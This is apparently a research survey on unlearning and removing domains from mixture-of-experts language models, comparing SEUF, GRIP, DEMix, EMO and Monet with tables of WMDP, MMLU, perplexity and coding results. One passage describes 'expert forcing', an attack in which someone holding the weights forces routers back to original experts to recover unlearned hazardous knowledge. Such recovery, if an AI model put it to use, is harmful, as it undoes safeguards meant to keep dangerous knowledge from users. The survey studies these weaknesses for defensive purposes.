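In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning methods designed for ordinary transformers seriously damage mixture-of-experts models. They measured forgetting with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and general ability with MMLU. This table shows the results of gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly.

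| Parameters trained | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.0% |
| Routers and experts | 29.5% | 33.9% | 24.6% | 31.5% |
| Routers only | 25.3% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 33.2% |
| Experts only | 25.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 34.4% |

Training only the routers reduced both models' accuracy on WMDP to chance. The experts were unchanged, so they still contained whatever hazardous knowledge they had before, but the models no longer used it. General ability also fell most of the way to chance.

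Training can lower the forget loss by erasing knowledge from the experts or by sending the text to other experts. According to *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), rerouting is easier because one small matrix controls the choice among all the experts in a layer. Zhu and colleagues also observed larger gradients for the router than for the experts, so training changes the routing first.

Zhuang and colleagues found that before unlearning, six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite processed most of the hazardous text. During training, the routers chose steadily fewer of these original experts for that text. This happened even when the routers were frozen, because changes to the experts in one layer alter the hidden states that the next router receives. Training then also modified the newly chosen experts, which contained little of the target knowledge. Zhuang and colleagues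 attribute the loss of general ability to these modifications.

Their own method, SEUF, trains only one expert in the whole model, together with its router weights. It picks the expert with the highest average router weight on the forget set and adds a penalty that keeps the router sending tokens to it:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \lVert g - a \rVert^2$$

Here g is the list of router weights for the layer, and a is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. The next table shows the results with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's hidden states on the forget set.

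| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.5% |
| RMU alone | 26.1% | 35.6% | 25.3% | 45.4% |
| RMU on the chosen expert | 25.4% | 53.5% | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1% | 59.5% | 27.2% | 51.8% |

In Qwen1.5-MoE, training the chosen expert removed nearly all of the model's above-chance performance on WMDP and lowered its MMLU score by about 6 points. This loss is selective, but it does not prove that the chosen expert stored the hazardous knowledge. Training can make an expert disrupt the hidden state, which spoils the answer wherever the knowledge is stored. The DeepSeek result supports this explanation, because training a random expert caused slightly more forgetting than training the chosen one, although it also lowered the MMLU score more.

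Spreading the training over more experts, and over more layers, did more damage to the model's general ability. At the same level of forgetting with gradient ascent, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 51.0 percent on MMLU after training one expert, 46.5 percent after training six in the same layer, and 25.7 percent after training six in different layers.

Zhu and colleagues object that unlearning in a single expert leaves the knowledge in the other experts that the router originally used. To test this, they simulated an attack they call expert forcing, in which someone who has the model's weights forces the router to use its original experts. Zhuang and colleagues had tested SEUF with adversarial prompts and recovered nothing, but a prompt can influence the router only indirectly.

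Zhu and colleagues' method, GRIP, trains all the experts but restricts changes to the router. For each token in the retain set, the scores of the chosen experts must stay the same, and no other expert's score may rise enough to enter the top k. In the four-expert example, the scores were 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router picked experts 1 and 2. Training may not change their scores for this token, but it may raise expert 3's score by less than 1 and expert 4's by less than 2.

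Enforcing this for every retained token would take too much computation, so GRIP approximates it. In two models with 14.3 and 30 billion parameters, the Jaccard similarity between the experts chosen before and after unlearning was at least 0.94 on the retain set, compared with 0.21–0.45 for earlier methods. Recovery of the forgotten knowledge through expert forcing fell from 11 to 3 percent. The constraint applies to the retain set, so it only indirectly limits rerouting of the hazardous text, which could still account for some of the forgetting.

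Masked experts stay in the model, so anyone who has the weights can remove the mask and restore whatever those experts contributed. Unlearning by rerouting has the same weakness.

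## Training experts to follow domains

Ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping domains in separate experts, so researchers have used three methods to separate them. DEMix gives each expert a labelled domain. EMO uses no labels but makes all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. Monet splits each layer into hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, so that each can cover something narrow.

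### One expert per label

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on eight sources of text: newswire sentences, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and product reviews. They treated each source as a domain and gave it one expert in every feed-forward layer. During training, all of a document's tokens go through the expert for its labeled domain in every layer. DEMix therefore needs no learned router, and it needs no load-balancing loss because every expert trains on the same amount of text.

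The researchers tested each expert on all eight domains. Each expert predicted its own domain better than the other experts did, which is evidence of functional specialization. The experts for web pages and news also did fairly well on other domains, probably because those sources cover many subjects.

Routing by domain label helped small models more than large ones. With 125 million parameters in use per token, DEMix had an average perplexity of 18.4, compared with 19.9 for an ordinary model trained on the same balance of domains. With 1.3 billion, DEMix was slightly worse than the ordinary model, at 13.8 compared with 13.6. Fixed labels can hurt when a domain is varied, because they prevent its expert from learning from related text in other domains.

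New text often has no label. DEMix then estimates the probability of each domain from the text so far, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(D=j \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{P(x_{<t} \mid D=j)\,P(D=j)}{\sum_{j'} P(x_{<t} \mid D=j')\,P(D=j')}$$

Here x with the subscript <t is the text before the current token. The first factor in the numerator is the probability that the model assigns to this text when it uses only expert j, and P(D = j) is the prior probability of domain j. Suppose there are two experts, one for medicine and one for law, and the medical expert assigns the text three times the probability that the legal expert does. With equal priors, the estimates are 0.75 for medicine and 0.25 for law. If earlier text has raised the prior for medicine to 0.9, the estimate for medicine is (3 × 0.9)/(3 × 0.9 + 0.1), or about 0.96.

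DEMix weights its experts by these estimates. In the largest model, this lowered average perplexity on the eight training domains from 13.8 to 13.4. On eight new sources, such as tweets and computer code, perplexity was 17.0, compared with 21.1 for the best single expert. The estimates also show how much the labels overlap. For Reddit comments, the model assigned about 80 percent of the probability to Reddit, 11 percent to web pages and 8 percent to news.

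### Removing a labelled expert

Gururangan and colleagues switched off one expert at a time in the smallest model and measured perplexity on that expert's domain. For comparison, they retrained the model with out-of-copyright books in place of that domain's data.

| Domain | All experts | Domain's expert removed | Model never trained on the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
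| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing the expert moved perplexity 83 percent of the way to that of a model retrained without data from the domain. This is strong evidence that the expert is necessary for predicting text in its domain, and the comparison with a retrained model makes the result easier to interpret than a drop in a test score. But perplexity on court opinions reflects legal style and formatting as well as legal knowledge, and the researchers did not test whether the model could still answer questions about law.

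For medical papers, removing the expert eliminated only 65 percent of the model's advantage from training on them. The other seven experts had never trained on those papers, so the remaining advantage probably comes from the attention layers and token embeddings, which had. Gururangan and colleagues therefore warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model forgets that expert's domain.

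On web pages and news, the model with the expert removed did worse than a comparison model that had never seen the domain. The researchers conjecture that most domain-specific learning happens inside the experts. But the comparison model also had an eighth expert, trained on books, and its attention layers had never adapted to an expert that was later removed. Either difference could explain part of the result.

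The experiment did not measure selectivity, since the results cover only the domain whose expert was missing. If labels alone choose the experts, removal is selective by design, because no medical token uses the legal expert and removing it can't change the output on medical text. But the removal experiment mixed the experts, so removing the expert for web pages would also affect Reddit comments, where that expert has about a tenth of the weight.

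Two later label-based designs, Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo, train separate experts on predefined domains and then merge them into one model, according to *EMO*.

### A shared pool for each document

Domain labels for a whole training corpus are hard to obtain, and they fix the domains in advance. EMO instead uses the fact that a document usually stays on one subject. During training, it selects a pool of experts for each document, and the router can send the document's tokens only to experts in that pool.

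To choose the pool, EMO averages the router's probabilities over all T tokens of the document and takes the d experts with the highest averages:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

For each token, it then sets the probabilities of experts outside the pool to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and picks the top k as usual. The next table shows an invented example with four experts, three tokens, a pool of two and k = 1.

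| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Ordinary choice | Choice from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.23 | | |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest averages, so they form the pool. An ordinary router would send token C to expert 3. EMO sends it to expert 2, with a rescaled probability of 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. Training then improves expert 2 on tokens like C, including function words that an ordinary model might send to the same expert in every document. An expert therefore learns to handle whatever tokens occur in documents whose pool includes it.

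Balancing load across only a few documents would spread each document's tokens over all the experts, which conflicts with restricting them to a pool. EMO therefore balances load across the global batch, and training was less stable without this.

The size of the pool also varies at random during training, from k to the total number of routed experts. A model trained with only one pool size works well only at that size. In shorter runs, a version trained only with pools of 32 scored 36.6 percent on MMLU with 32 experts available, but 29.6 percent with eight and 33.6 percent with all of them. A version trained with random sizes scored 37.0 percent with 32 experts, 33.7 percent with eight and 38.1 percent with all of them.

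### EMO and its ordinary twin

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and eight experts run per token. Its developers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase. They also trained a baseline with the same architecture and data but ordinary routing.

| Test | Ordinary baseline | EMO |
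|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO is slightly behind the baseline on four of the five rows, and it also trails on those four in shorter runs on 130 billion tokens. The pool therefore probably makes performance slightly worse when the whole model is in use, although *EMO* describes the two models as matching.

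EMO's benefit appears when most of the experts are removed. For each of 16 subject categories in MMLU and 13 in MMLU-Pro, the researchers ranked the experts in every layer by their average router probability on sample questions from that category, and kept only the top ones. With a quarter of the experts kept, EMO lost about 1 percentage point, while the ordinary baseline lost about 10. With an eighth kept, EMO lost about 3 points and the baseline about 15.

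Correcting for guessing makes these losses look larger. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, EMO's score fell from 42.8 percent to 41.4 percent with 32 experts, 39.9 percent with 16, and 36.1 percent with eight. It therefore kept 92, 84, and 62 percent of its margin above chance, respectively. A 15-point loss would take the baseline from 42.4 percent to about 27 percent, close to guessing.

Two controls support the claim that the selected experts are specific to their subjects. Performance quickly fell to chance as random subsets of EMO's experts shrank. On the catch-all "other" category of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, small subsets scored lower than models of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers left that category out of their averages because it does not represent a specific subject. A direct test would have run the subset chosen for law on medicine, as Dong and colleagues did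 with DeepSeek-R1, but the paper does not include one.

A single sample prompt with several worked questions was enough to select the experts. Choosing between router probabilities and EASY-EP mattered little, although it had made a large difference in DeepSeek-R1. With the ordinary baseline, EASY-EP did better than router probabilities when many experts remained, but performance still dropped sharply as the number of experts fell.

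The researchers conclude that ordinary training does not support the use of small subsets of experts. This is well established for their baseline, but the claim is too broad for ordinarily trained models in general. DeepSeek-V3-0324 kept about nine tenths of its average score with a quarter of its experts, although it is far larger than the baseline and a quarter of its experts is still 64 per layer.

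EMO's method also works to some extent on a finished model. The researchers took an ordinary model trained on 1 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more using document pools. It then scored 42.3 percent on MMLU with all its experts and 38.8 percent with only 32, a loss of 3.5 points. Five percent more training removed much of the accuracy loss that the ordinary model suffers when experts are removed, which suggests that its experts were already fairly close to a usable division by subject.

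### Topics and parts of speech

To see how EMO divides text, the researchers took the first 100 tokens from each of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their router probabilities. A language model then described each cluster. Its descriptions of the baseline's clusters included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while those of EMO's clusters included health and wellness, US politics and elections, and film and music reviews.

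Most tokens from one EMO document fell into the same cluster, which is unsurprising because training made a document's tokens share a pool of experts. Different documents on the same topic also used similar experts, which is more informative because the training rule included no information about which documents belonged together. Across 24 human-labelled domains of web text, most pairs of domains had a cosine similarity in expert use above 0.6 in the baseline, while in EMO similarities were mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers. Early layers showed little division by domain in either model.

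The first token of each document had its own cluster because it has no context to indicate a subject. From the second token onwards, routing usually kept the same pattern for the rest of the document. This early choice would suit a document with one subject better than one that changes subject halfway.

The baseline's grammatical clusters may not be typical of other models. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) lists labels for the 128 experts in one layer. Many of the labels are subjects, such as "Java and Android programming", while others combine unrelated topics, such as "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". But an expert with a topical label could still receive many prepositions, because labels for experts and clusters of tokens measure different things.

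### Switching off a domain in EMO

*EMO* proposes disabling some groups of experts after training. A service for children could exclude the experts for gambling or adult content, and a developer could restrict access to experts for biomedical knowledge that might be misused. The researchers don't test this in the main experiments or the appendices. They always keep the experts for a domain and discard the others, so their results are evidence that those experts are sufficient for the domain, but not that they are necessary for it or that removing them would affect only that domain.

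Only one experiment, on updating, returned a subset to the full model. The researchers fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts and put it back among the others. The full model improved, but not to the level of the fine-tuned subset alone. The other experts therefore still influence how the full model handles the subset's domain.

### A quarter of a million tiny experts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Monet* that an expert handles unrelated topics because its layer has too few experts. They raised the number to 262,144 per layer and used neither labels nor document boundaries.

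Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet builds them from halves. Each layer has 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and every pairing counts as an expert, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144. In the simpler of two versions, the expert that combines first half i with second half j computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

where U and V are matrices, b and c are constant vectors and σ is the nonlinear function. The router scores the two sets of halves separately, and the weight of an expert is the product of the weights of its halves.

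In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each half has 16 neurons, so the 512 halves together have 8,192, the usual size of a feed-forward layer in a model of that width. The GreaterWrong post *Monet: Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers Explained* points out that Monet therefore has about as many parameters as an ordinary transformer, apart from the routers. It also needs at least as much computation, because it runs all the halves and multiplies most of the results by zero. Monet thus gives up the efficiency of a mixture-of-experts model to get experts that are easier to interpret and remove.

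Evidence from image models supports the idea that experts become more specialized as their number grows. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) removed one expert at a time from an image classifier and measured the loss of accuracy for each class. As the number of experts increased from 32 to 1,024, the losses became concentrated on fewer classes. However, image classes have clearer boundaries than subjects in text.

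Park and colleagues give examples of Monet experts that respond to US states, chemical compounds or cartilage. One expert responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian", so these experts distinguish meanings and not only tokens. According to the GreaterWrong post, however, the researchers do not measure how many experts respond to a single concept. One of the experts they present under biology responds to "tort" in "tortoiseshell", "tortilla" and "torture", which is a spelling pattern.

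### Masking subjects in Monet

Park and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into 14 domains. They assigned an expert to a domain if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other domain. Each domain had 2.2 percent of the experts on average, and about two thirds of experts had no domain. They then masked one domain's experts at a time in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and tested it on all 14 domains. These are the results for seven of the domains.

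| Experts masked | Domain's score before | Domain's score after | Average change in the other 13 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40.5% | 35.8% | −0.42 points |
| Business | 47.5% | 42.9% | −0.05 points |
| Chemistry | 29.6% | 24.1% | −0.28 points |
| Health | 38.5% | 35.3% | +0.04 points |
| Law | 32.1% | 31.3% | −0.20 points |
| Computer science | 28.3% | 27.3% | −0.51 points |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 22.2% | +0.03 points |

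In all 14 cases, the masked domain lost more than the others did on average, so the removal is selective. Unlike most removal experiments, this test has the full set of scores. But the effects are small. Masking the health experts removed 24 percent of the model's above-chance ability in health, and masking the law experts removed 11 percent in law. The model kept most of its ability in both subjects, so those experts were not strictly necessary.

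Several scores were close to what guessing would give from the start, which limits what the test can detect. Mathematics began at 25.3 percent, so its drop to 22.2 percent cannot represent a loss of mathematical ability. Engineering lost 4.1 points, but that is only six of its 145 questions.

Some side effects were also larger than the averages. Masking the chemistry experts lowered the biology score by 2.4 points. Masking the computer science experts lowered engineering by 2.1 points and business by 1.8, more than the 1.1-point drop in computer science itself. The GreaterWrong post nevertheless gives computer science as its example of a subject that Monet can unlearn cleanly.

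Park and colleagues ran similar tests on OLMoE-1B-7B and on an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. This table shows the results averaged over the 14 domains.

| Model | What they masked | Average loss in the target domain | Average loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4 billion parameters | Experts with at least twice the routing probability | 2.7 points | 0.2 points |
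| OLMoE-1B-7B | Experts most often ranked first in the domain | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Ordinary transformer | Neurons most active in the domain | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |

Monet is clearly the most selective, but the comparison with OLMoE is uneven. No OLMoE expert met the researchers' rule for Monet, so they used a looser one, which is more likely to pick experts that also matter in other domains. They did not mask random or equally active experts in any of the models.

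Masking OLMoE's computer science experts lowered its computer science score from 39.5 to 30.0 percent, a loss of about two thirds of the score above chance, while the other domains lost 0.4 points on average. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to removing one subject from an ordinarily trained model. It is an exception, though, since masking the law experts lowered law by 8.0 points and the other domains by 5.0. The computer science result has not been repeated on other questions, so it is hard to tell whether OLMoE has separable experts for computer science or whether one of 14 attempts happened to look that way.

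### Masking programming languages

The effects were much larger for programming languages. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and used the same rule to choose experts for six languages. They measured pass@100, an estimate of the share of problems the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

| Experts masked | Share of experts | Language's score before | Language's score after | Average change in the other five |
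|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | 31.6% | 1.1% | −1.1 points |
| PHP | 3.4% | 28.2% | 1.6% | −1.1 points |
| Lua | 3.1% | 17.0% | 1.2% | −0.6 points |
| Java | 5.2% | 28.7% | 8.4% | −1.8 points |
| C++ | 4.1% | 27.4% | 12.2% | −1.8 points |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | 30.4% | 21.3% | −1.4 points |

The model needed the masked experts to write Python, PHP and Lua, and masking the experts for one of these languages mainly affected that language. JavaScript lost the least, although it had the most experts masked. It shares much of its syntax with Java and C++, so the remaining experts may have been able to write it. The largest side effect was a 5.3-point drop in Python when the researchers masked the Java experts.

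When asked to complete a Python function that returns the length of a string, the masked model wrote a C-style program. For another Python problem, it wrote shell commands that start a web server. The model may therefore have failed partly because it could not stay in Python, rather than because it could not solve the problem, although the second answer had nothing to do with the task. The most separable domains, like Swahili in Qwen3-30B-A3B, are those with their own vocabulary and grammar.

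All of these models are small. The largest Monet has 4.1 billion parameters, and Park and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens, a tenth as many as EMO. *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures*, a status report from a developer building on Monet, still treats the interpretability of such experts as an open question.

### The designs and the five claims

| Claim | DEMix | EMO | Monet |
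|---|---|---|---|
| Routing preference | Imposed by labels | Strong, learned from document boundaries | Strong for about a third of the experts |
| Functional specialization | Each expert predicts its own domain best | Indirect evidence from subsets | Selected examples and masking |
| Sufficiency | One expert per domain nearly matches the mixture | Shown with an eighth to a quarter of the experts | Not tested |
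| Necessity | Strong evidence from perplexity | Not tested | Strong for some programming languages, weak for most subjects |
| Selectivity | Guaranteed if labels alone choose the experts | Not tested | Shown, with small effects for subjects |

With DEMix, a developer can remove only a domain that was labeled before training, but knows exactly which expert to remove. With EMO or Monet, a developer can choose a domain after training, but must use sample text to find its experts and may miss some.

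### Where a removed domain can remain

In all three designs, the attention layers and token embeddings process every token and learn from every domain. In DEMix, the model kept a third of its advantage on medical papers without the medical expert, which gives a rough idea of how much domain knowledge these shared parts can hold. EMO's shared expert also learns from every domain, and removing routed experts leaves that knowledge in place.

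Experts for one domain can learn about another from documents that mention it. For example, a news report about a drug trial trains the news experts on medicine. When Gururangan and colleagues ran DEMix on COVID-19 papers, it divided the probability among three domains: medical papers, news articles and newswire sentences. Its news experts were therefore evidently useful for medical text.

EMO's random pool sizes spread a domain across even more experts. The size is equally likely to be any number from 8 to 127, so the expert ranked 33rd for a document has a 79 percent chance of being in its pool (95 of the 120 possible sizes include it). Removing the top 32 experts would leave that expert in place. However, a document's eight highest-ranked experts are always in its pool. The other experts have never had to process such a document without them, so removing the top experts might do more damage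 in EMO than in an ordinary model.

In Monet, each expert is a pairing of two halves, and each half also belongs to 511 other experts. Masking an expert blocks only that pairing, so the parameters that processed chemistry remain in use for other text unless the researcher masks every expert that shares them.
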